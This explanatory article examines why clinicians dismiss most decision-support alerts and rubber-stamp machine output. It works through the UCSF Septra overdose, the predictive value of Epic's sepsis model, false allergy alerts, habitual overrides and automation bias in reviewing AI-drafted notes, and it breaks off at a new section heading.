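# Alert fatigue and rubber-stamping in clinical decision support: why safety checks by clinicians become formalities

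## How alerts in patient records work, and how one overdose passed every check

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists warnings, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the program clinicians use to read patients' charts and order drugs and tests. A familiar example is the pop-up that appears when a doctor orders a drug to which the patient is allergic. Clinicians dismiss most such pop-ups. People in medicine have long disputed whether this makes patients less safe or only shows that most of the warnings are poor. The dispute has widened since hospitals began using AI systems that draft notes, messages and diagnoses for a clinician to approve.

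### How a rule turns an order into an alert

Suppose a doctor orders Septra, a common antibiotic, for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The order triggers the software to check Septra against the patient's current medicines, using a table of known interactions. The table lists Septra with warfarin because Septra strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding, so the software warns the doctor on screen. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or continue and pick a reason from a menu, such as that the benefit outweighs the risk or that the patient has taken the two together before.

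The check can only be as good as the table of rules and the patient's medicine list. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the table held about 5,000 interaction rules, which a committee had taken from commercial suppliers and reviewed. Hospitals often buy such tables, and the choice of supplier affects which alerts doctors see. The emergency department in *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* moved to a cheaper supplier and lost alerts for duplicate drugs and for drugs that clash with a patient's disease. The medicine list can also be out of date. If a patient stopped warfarin last month and nobody updated the chart, the alert still fires. The rules also can't account for anything the doctor knows but hasn't entered.

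Drug interaction alerts like this one are among the most widespread. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* estimates that up to 65% of hospital inpatients receive at least one potentially harmful drug combination. Allergy alerts compare a new order with the allergies on record. Dose alerts compare the amount with a permitted range, which may depend on age, weight or kidney function, and duplicate alerts fire when the patient already has an order for the same drug or a close relative. Care reminders point to something missing, such as an overdue vaccination or blood test. The newest alerts use a predictive model, a formula fitted to the records of past patients, to turn a patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score for a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because the score is a matter of degree, unlike a drug rule that is either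 met or not, someone at the hospital has to choose the level that triggers an alert.

A passive alert is a line of text beside the order that the doctor can read or ignore. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the clinician must answer or close before going on. Clinicians override an alert when they continue with the order or visit without doing what the alert recommends. A soft stop is an alert that the person it interrupts can override. A hard stop blocks that person until the order is changed or somebody else releases it. Dwell time is how many seconds an alert stays open, which researchers use as a rough sign of whether anyone read it.

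In studies cited by the trade magazine For The Record, only about 3% to 6% of orders set off an alert, but a busy clinician places so many orders that this comes to dozens of interruptions a day. Clinicians usually override the alerts, up to 95% of the time according to *Finding Fault Default Alert*, a case commentary on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website. The problem is commonly called alert fatigue, which PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) describes as busy clinicians growing desensitized to alerts and then ignoring them or responding wrongly. The term implies that sheer exposure to alerts wears clinicians down, but a high override rate alone cannot show that this is the cause.

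### From printed reminders to a subsidized industry

Computer prompts for doctors predate pop-up alerts. *Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976) tested them on physicians in an outpatient clinic. The prompts were printed on paper and came with the form for the visit. They suggested examining a symptom, ordering a test or changing a treatment. One group of residents (doctors in training) received them for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. According to a later commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, doctors at every level of training acted on the suggestions about twice as often when they had the printout. A follow-up, *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), again found that reminders raised the response rate. It also tested adding references to the medical literature,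 with reprints of the articles close at hand, but this made no significant difference and did not get the physicians to read the articles. That is not alarming for a routine blood test, but it means that doctors were acting on a computer's prompts without looking into the grounds for them from very early on. By the time of the two-year randomized trial in *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984), the system used 1,490 rules.

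In the 1990s a few academic hospitals had their doctors enter orders directly into a computer, so that a warning could reach the doctor before the order was sent. Ordering systems do cut prescribing errors markedly, but PSNet attributes much of the gain to standard doses and legible orders, and rates the alerts themselves as modestly effective at best. Most American hospitals and practices stayed on paper until the stimulus law of 2009, which put about $30 billion into electronic records. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, paid providers that could show "meaningful use" of a certified system. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), estimated in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the share of hospitals and doctors' offices working digitally rose from 10% in 2008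 to more than 70% by 2015. His figures come from a conversation rather than a survey, but the direction is undisputed. Wachter thinks the money was well spent but that the speed caused problems. In a speech reported in The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he argued that most industries go digital over ten or twenty years and deal with problems as they surface, whereas the subsidy "turbocharged" the change in medicine.

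### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 Wachter's hospital, UCSF, gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of Septra in a single dose, when the correct dose was one tablet. Wachter interviewed the people involved and built a book, *The Digital Doctor*, around the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that UCSF had the best computer system money could buy, so the same thing could happen anywhere. That account, like several others, rounds the number of tablets up to 39.

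The boy had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and he took one Septra tablet twice a day at home. He had come in for a colonoscopy. Prescribers calculate doses from body weight for patients under 40 kg, as PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* explains, so an ordering screen for children has to handle both milligrams and milligrams per kilogram. A mix-up between these units led to the overdose. It began when a pharmacist, trying to get the order right, asked the resident to revise her original entry so that the dose would be 160 mg, the content of one tablet. She typed 160, but the system defaulted to the unit used in the last entry, and the original order was in milligrams per kilogram, according to Salber in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*.

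So the order now stood at 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight. Since a double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient by which doctors measure the dose, the number of tablets came out equal to his weight in kilograms:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets

UCSF's current guide, *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, caps a single oral dose at 160 mg for milder infections and 320 mg for severe ones. The boy's order was about nineteen times the higher limit.

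The software flagged the overdose, but the doctor dismissed the alert. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. The rule could detect that the dose was out of range, but the display did little to convey by how much. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), a report on a talk by Wachter, describes a system that could not distinguish a grave error from a minor inaccuracy, so a 39-fold overdose looked much like a rounding difference. The doctor also had a reason to think the order was fine, because she saw the number she had meant to type and the mistake was in the unit next to it.

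An alert fired for the pharmacist too, with the same result. The pharmacist had the best chance of catching the error, knowing what a dose of Septra looks like and having asked for this one to be 160 mg. But Wachter told Lean Blog that the pharmacist was working with three colleagues in a space the size of a motorhome, with alerts coming up on every other medication. The interviewer, who had read the book, recalled that the pharmacist also knew the doctor to be good and assumed the dose was part of some new research protocol.

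The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which fetched the drug and quantity ordered without checking whether the quantity made sense. In the paper era, a technician would have poured the tablets out of a jar, and Wachter thinks that person would have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), by a surgeon who writes under that name, includes the same guess about a pharmacist counting by hand. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one. The hospital had not thought of counting pills as a safety check, so nobody replaced that check when the robot took over the counting.

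The last check was the nurse, who had the pills in front of her and found the dose odd. She had been at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the first packet instead. Hospitals put barcodes on drugs to make sure that the nurse gives what the order specifies, and the scanner confirmed the drug and showed that 38 more were to come. "The barcode's job is to defend the order," Wachter told Lean Blog. The nurse thought the scan had checked the order itself. She also reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist must already have approved it. They had, but each had done so by closing a warning about the dose she doubted.

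The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. He later complained of anxiety, tingling and numbness, then had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care. The hospital fired nobody and later changed the software and its procedures. According to Skeptical Scalpel's summary, the hospital's formal inquiry found an overcomplicated ordering program, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, an overloaded satellite pharmacy, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning their seniors or the computer.

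One case cannot show how often this happens, and the people involved explained their actions after they knew the outcome. It does show how hard it is to assign blame. In PSNet's *New Insights Safety and Health IT*, Wachter says that when an error gets through because a clinician ignored an alert on a day with 57 others, the technology caused the harm, even if most people would not count it that way. Others would blame the doctor, who had a correct warning on the screen and closed it.

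### Dismissing a right warning, approving a wrong output

The doctor and the pharmacist trusted the computer too little when they closed its alerts, while the nurse trusted it too much. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the other. If people dismiss correct warnings because incorrect ones surround them, the hospital can try to remove the incorrect ones. But someone who approves a wrong order, note or diagnosis from the computer usually has no warning to dismiss. The output looks finished, and any doubt has to come from the reviewer.

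AI tools have made this second situation an everyday one. In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), Stanford physician Euan Ashley described using an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The draft was so well written that Ashley's attention drifted during proofreading. It listed a drug the patient was not taking, and Ashley read three words past it before noticing. Wachter, the guest, replied that this was the first time, and asked what would happen on the fiftieth, after 49 good notes. Wachter called checking a machine that is usually right "a task we were not built for" and had almost no ideas for making people better at it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

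Hospitals nonetheless rely on clinician review, in which a clinician must check and approve a machine's output before it takes effect. People in the AI field often call this having a "human in the loop". The review is rubber-stamping when the clinician approves the output without examining it in a way that could have led them to reject it. Rubber-stamping can look identical to a real review from the outside, since both end in a click.

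There are four views on how much goes wrong with such checks, and why. The first is that most alerts are irrelevant to the patient concerned, so clinicians are usually right to dismiss them and the alerts are at fault. The second is that nobody can pay close attention for long to a machine that is nearly always correct. The third is that institutions are at fault, because they set up review steps without giving reviewers the time, information or authority to say no. The fourth is that clinician review is a real safeguard, because trained people who know the patient catch errors that software makes, and that lawmakers are right to rely on it.

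## The view that most alerts deserve to be dismissed

Doctors make no mistake when they dismiss a false warning, and the case for dismissing most warnings is that most are false. When a condition is uncommon, even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than true ones, because so many more patients don't have the condition than do. The best-documented example in hospitals is an alert for sepsis.

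### Why alerts for an uncommon condition are mostly wrong

Three numbers determine how often an alert is right. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of those patients for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it doesn't fire. Out of all patients, then, a fraction equal to sensitivity × prevalence get a correct alert, and a fraction equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) get a false one. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct:

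positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA Internal Medicine what they called the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals that use Epic Systems' electronic health record ran the model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The researchers applied it to about 38,500 past hospitalizations at their hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of these, and at the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

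Take 1,000 such hospitalizations. Seventy patients have sepsis, and the alert fires for 23 of them. Of the 930 without sepsis, 17% set it off anyway, which makes 158 false alerts. The hospital gets 181 alerts, on 18% of its patients, and 23 of the 181 are correct:

23 / (23 + 158) = 12.7%, or about one in eight

The study reported 12%, since the exact prevalence was slightly under 7%. An alert therefore raised a patient's chance of sepsis from about 7% to about 12%, which gives a doctor little to go on. Even a model that caught all 70 cases at the same specificity would be wrong in about seven alerts out of ten, because so many patients without sepsis would still trigger it.

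Epic had reported much better performance. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to how the company built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that the company had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Epic replied that Michigan had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to look at many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model was already missing 67% of sepsis cases and would miss more at a higher threshold.

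### The sepsis model since 2021

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original. The study tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did the same at three hospitals around Boston, but did not retrain the model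 first.

| Evaluation | Version | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan study of 2021, from Fierce Healthcare | 1 | 7% | 33% | 83% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | 1.8–6.4% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 83–96% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 2.9% | 82% | 81% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 3.3% | 62% | 88% | 14.5% |

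The new version is clearly the better model. A 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, cited by Dutta and colleagues, measured how often each version scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. The original did so 77% of the time and the new one 90%. But the predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, has barely improved. At Michigan, sensitivity nearly doubled with no loss of specificity, yet the predictive value rose only from 12% to 13% because sepsis was rarer in the newer sample, at 4.1% of visits. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of alerts were correct, even among thresholds that few patients reached.

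These figures count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can alert repeatedly for the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. That is 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when they counted by patient. Wong and colleagues reported 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The count by patient suits a hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist, but the hourly count is closer to what a nurse or doctor on the ward would experience.

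### When it pays to read an alert

Even an alert that is usually wrong may be worth reading if the rare correct one prevents something terrible. Reading pays when

p × q × H > c

where p is the chance that the alert is right, q is the chance that reading a correct alert changes the decision, H is the harm that the change averts, and c is the cost of the interruption. H and c must be in the same unit. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that averting the harm is worth 500 interruptions and that one correct alert in ten changes what the doctor does. With p at 12%, as for the original sepsis model, each alert is worth 0.12 × 0.1 × 500 = 6 interruptions, and the doctor should read it. With p at 4% it is worth two. The break-even point is 2%. At 1%, each alert returns half of what it costs, and a doctor who knows this does better to ignore the whole class, correct alerts included, because finding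 them costs more than they are worth.

A low q can make an alert worthless even when p is respectable. If the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, a correct sepsis alert adds nothing. The Michigan researchers wrote in 2021 that the original model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later analysis that used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and found the model no more accurate than a coin toss. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from treatment decisions doctors had already made.

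The burden of an interruption, c, is the hardest term to estimate. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics and found that the median clinician spent under a minute a month on them. The real total was higher, because the count left out drug interaction and duplicate alerts, which the researchers could not time. They concluded that time was unlikely to be the problem and that the harm came from interrupting other work, which can lead to mistakes such as placing an order for the wrong patient. If so, c is several times larger than the two or three seconds a typical pop-up stays open.

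Two studies give rough estimates of how many drug alerts are issued for each harm prevented. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied electronic prescribing by 2,321 clinicians in Massachusetts and asked an expert panel how much harm the alerts had probably prevented. The panel's answers implied 331 alerts for each adverse drug event (harm to a patient caused by a medicine) prevented. Genco, Forster and Flaten (2016), in *Clinically inconsequential alerts*, studied opioid prescribing in an emergency department and counted more than 123 unnecessary alerts for each event prevented.

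If a clinician spent ten seconds on each of the 331 alerts, preventing one adverse event would take about 55 minutes. That seems a short time to spend preventing a hospital admission but rather a long time to spend preventing an upset stomach, and the panel classed 228 of the 402 prevented events as minor. On reading time alone, the case for ignoring drug alerts is weaker than it seems from the ratio of 331 to one, so it depends on the interruption itself doing harm.

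The case for dismissing alerts is much stronger for some than for others. Weingart and colleagues estimated that a tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the adverse events prevented. If that means a tenth of the alerts clinicians saw, that group prevented one event per 55 alerts, and the rest prevented one per 745. If preventing an average adverse event is worth 300 interruptions, only the first group is worth reading. Weingart and colleagues recommended that the software suppress the low-value alerts.

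### Why allergy alerts are so often false

The sepsis model makes errors because sepsis is hard to predict. Clinicians override allergy alerts even more often, although these alerts only have to compare two entries in a chart and should be more accurate.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyzed every allergy alert that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital received in 2023. There were 101,492 alerts, an average of 11 for each patient who had any, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the hospital had given the patient the same drug before. In 52%, it had done so after someone entered the allergy in the chart, so the patient had apparently taken the drug since then without harm. The software issued these alerts anyway because its rule didn't account for doses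 the patient had already received.

The rule also covers drugs that are only related to the one on the allergy list. Only 9.7% of the alerts fired because the drug ordered was itself on the list. Another 65.8% fired because the two drugs belonged to the same class, as when a doctor orders codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. The remaining 24.5% came from broader groups of drugs that might provoke a shared reaction. For example, an allergy to Bactrim, the same antibiotic as the Septra in the UCSF case, triggers a warning about furosemide, a common diuretic.

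The allergy list itself is another problem, because patients and staff use it to record all sorts of bad experiences. More than half of the Alabama alerts concerned opioids, which commonly cause nausea and itching in people who are not allergic to them. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, examined ten years of opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals and found that 38.2% of the recorded reactions were ones that do not involve the immune system, such as stomach upset. Such an entry can set off an alert each time a doctor orders a related painkiller, until someone removes it from the chart.

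Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts based on earlier doses. This assumes that patients tolerated those doses, which the researchers did not confirm from the notes. Some reactions are delayed or go unrecorded, and a few drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who has taken them safely before. Still, when a doctor renews a painkiller that the patient took yesterday, that dose is better evidence than the allergy list. Other kinds of drug alert may be no better. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant, though the sample was deliberately drawn from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

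### What a policy of ignoring throws away

The rule above compares averages, so a clinician who ignores a class of alerts treats every alert in it as average. The UCSF overdose shows the danger. Most dose alerts concern small deviations, so the typical harm averted is small and ignoring them looks sensible. The alert for 38½ tablets belonged to the same class, but it warned of an overdose that endangered a boy's life. The doctor could have found this out only by reading the alert, which is the effort the policy is meant to save.

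Some hospitals build such a policy into their software by muting an alert for several hours after it fires. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the sepsis model and found that its ability to distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, already modest when measured hour by hour, dropped to almost nothing. They think this happens because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hides the later, correct alert. A nurse who dismisses a patient's third sepsis alert after dismissing the first two also risks missing a correct one.

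A low predictive value also doesn't show how much clinicians lose by ignoring alerts. Both versions of the sepsis model were right about one time in eight at Michigan. Doctors lost little by ignoring the original, since it seldom flagged a case before they suspected it. The new version flagged 60% of cases, and its correct alerts came a median of 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, according to Wong and colleagues. At another of their sites the lead was only 1.4 hours. A clinician who kept ignoring alerts after the upgrade would miss far more useful warnings, even though the share of false alarms was about the same.

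Even the original Epic model's alerts may have been worth heeding at one hospital. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They don't put much weight on it, because the study identified sepsis cases from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

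The Alabama data can also be used to test this view. If prescribers dismiss allergy alerts because they can tell that the alerts are false, they should dismiss fewer when the patient has no record of taking the drug, and fewer still when the recorded reaction could kill. Masud and colleagues found almost no difference. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the rest. For reactions that can be life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, they overrode 98.5%. Many of those overrides may have been right, because the patient could have taken the drug safely at another hospital, or the dangerous reaction could have been to a drug only distantly related to the one ordered. But doctors who were weighing each alert would surely have stopped more often at a warning of anaphylaxis than at one of itching. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers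 informally that they often know when an allergy alert is about to appear and pick a meaningless reason to get past it, such as the menu's default.

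## The view that people cannot stay vigilant over a machine

Removing the false allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital would help only if prescribers read the remaining ones, and some psychologists and physicians doubt that they would. They think the limit is human attention. People close familiar screens out of habit, lose concentration when little happens, overlook rare things, and let a reliable machine do their checking. If they are right, better alerts or a better AI won't solve the problem, and a better AI may make clinicians check less carefully.

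### How closing an alert becomes a habit

Melissa Baysari and colleagues, who had watched doctors at work and interviewed them, proposed in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) that overriding becomes a habit under a heavy load of alerts. In their account, a cue such as the familiar look of the pop-up prompts the doctor to click with little conscious intention. They disputed the assumption, which researchers who count overrides tend to make, that the doctor read the alert and judged it irrelevant.

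Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for such a habit in the computer logs of a hospital in Singapore. The hospital had introduced a pop-up alert for patients with long-term urinary catheters who were at risk of infection. It appeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until somebody ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They closed 72.5% within three seconds and 13% within one.

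The researchers scored the strength of each physician's habit with a formula from learning theory:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α × [a(t) − H(t)]

Here H is the strength of the habit, a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α is the speed of learning. H starts at zero for every physician. With α at 0.05, one of three values the researchers tried, 14 dismissals in a row bring H above one half. If a physician with an H of 0.95 then acts on an alert, H drops only to 0.90, so one exception hardly weakens the habit. The odds that a physician would dismiss the next alert were 64% to 81% higher for each standard deviation increase in H. Interns and senior specialists closed the alerts about equally fast.

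The score is a running average of past dismissals, though, so anything that makes a physician dismiss several alerts in a row will look like a habit, including a belief that the catheter is a colleague's responsibility. The short times are stronger evidence, but they show only that physicians didn't read the text, which they must have known by the tenth alert. Not reading does little harm when an alert's text never changes. It is more dangerous with a dose alert like the one at UCSF, because the box looks familiar but the number inside it is new each time.

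Making alerts more relevant may not be enough to get people to read them again. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues had 127 university students enter drug orders in a hospital's prescribing software. Students who saw many alerts early on later spent about 10 seconds on each, compared with 15.6 seconds for those who saw few. Whether the early alerts were mostly relevant made no difference to the time spent. But the faster students responded correctly just as often. Nobody told the students whether their responses were right, so they had little chance to learn which alerts to trust.

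### Bainbridge and the impossible task

The classic argument against relying on a human monitor comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators of chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, and to watch the automatic system in case it fails.

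Experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an alarm system to monitor it, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers often tried to keep operators attentive by making them log instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clinicians can likewise pick an override reason from a menu in an electronic health record without paying attention to the alert.

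Bainbridge's deeper objection applies even to an operator who never tires. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task". A doctor reading a sepsis score is in much the same position.

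An operator can redo the computer's work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did this, and the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because they made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A clinician who reconstructs a whole visit from memory to verify an AI's note likewise loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Operators also get worse at the job they are meant to take over, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training because they rarely need a human to step in.

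### Why people miss what is rare

A reviewer can be wide awake and still miss an error because errors are rare. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters in medicine because screening looks for rare conditions. Three or four of every 1,000 North American women who have a screening mammogram have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

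*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of a missed target. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence a person demands before reporting one. When targets became rare, sensitivity did not reliably change, but the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, meaning that people became much more reluctant to report a target.

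This reluctance makes some sense. As with sepsis alerts, when a condition is rare, most cases that look like it are something else, so anyone who wants to be right as often as possible should ask for more evidence. But being right most often is the wrong aim for a safety check, because a missed cancer is far worse than a needless second look.

Attempts to reverse the change in criterion have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and this also produced more false alarms. Hospitals would have trouble copying it for AI output because they would have to plant errors, and Bainbridge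 had already warned that an operator who sees a computer fail more often will stop trusting it.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. This could happen in the emergency department that lost its duplicate-drug alerts when it changed supplier, because a doctor used to those alerts could take their absence to mean there was no duplicate. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong, as the UCSF nurse did when she accepted the barcode scanner's confirmation of 38½ tablets.

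Psychologists had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, which gives the person good reason to neglect the task that the machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, a hospital achieves little by reminding doctors to read AI drafts carefully.

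Medical writers have since applied these ideas to AI. In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is unreliable and that medicine relies on it too heavily to keep AI safe. They do not want to abolish review, and they suggest ways to design AI tools that would make clinicians' vigilance more effective. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant if an AI rarely errs and then miss the few errors it makes. An article in the BMJ (2026) objects that review falls to clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention. It traces the idea of keeping a clinician in the loop to engineering, where Bainbridge had published her criticism four decades earlier.

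### What happens to the check when the AI improves

Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 AI drafts, of which 10% contain a serious error, and catches 80% of the errors. The supplier then improves the AI until only 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error, and the clinician's detection rate falls to 60%. These detection rates are invented, but the drop of 20 percentage points is close to the 23-point drop in Wolfe's experiment.

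| | 10% of drafts wrong | 0.5% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 drafts | 100 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 3 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 |
| Drafts read per error caught | 12.5 | 333 |

Patients are much safer with the better AI, because two errors get through instead of 20. Weaker checking could cancel out the improvement only if the clinician's miss rate rose twentyfold, which is impossible for anyone who was already missing more than 5% of errors. But the review adds less than it did. At one minute per draft, the clinician spent about 12 minutes for each error caught before the upgrade and spends five and a half hours after it. A hospital that still counts on the clinician to catch 80% of errors will expect one to get through when the actual number is two.

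Wachter's question about the fiftieth note can be partly answered from the same figures. If 10% of notes are wrong, the chance of 49 good ones in a row is 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, so a reviewer would almost never see such a run, which breeds complacency. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance is 0.995^49, or 78%, and most reviewers would reach the fiftieth note without having seen a mistake.

Reviewers can also do damage by changing drafts that were right. With the first AI, the clinician would have to spoil 80 of the 900 correct drafts, or 9%, to undo the benefit of the review. With the second, spoiling three of 995, or 0.3%, would be enough. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay of August 2026, goes further. It argues that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms the two together, and that a human who is there to correct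 the AI will probably make the results worse. The essay makes this prediction for tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, and disputes the view of Wachter, whose latest book ranks AI-aided physicians as the best care.

The arithmetic supports the essay only if a spoiled draft does as much harm as a missed error. A clinician might introduce trivial errors into many drafts and still catch the one draft that would have killed someone. The low-prevalence effect also weakens the essay's argument, because people who grow reluctant to report a problem raise fewer false alarms too.

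If attention is the limit, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as an AI makes fewer of them, even if they try just as hard. Experiments in which clinicians check AI output can test this. Experience should help only partly, which fits the studies of search and habit. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted the criterion. Senior doctors may even be less likely to read alerts. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baysari's group in which senior doctors read 17% of their alerts and junior doctors read 78%.

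### How well laboratory findings carry over to clinics

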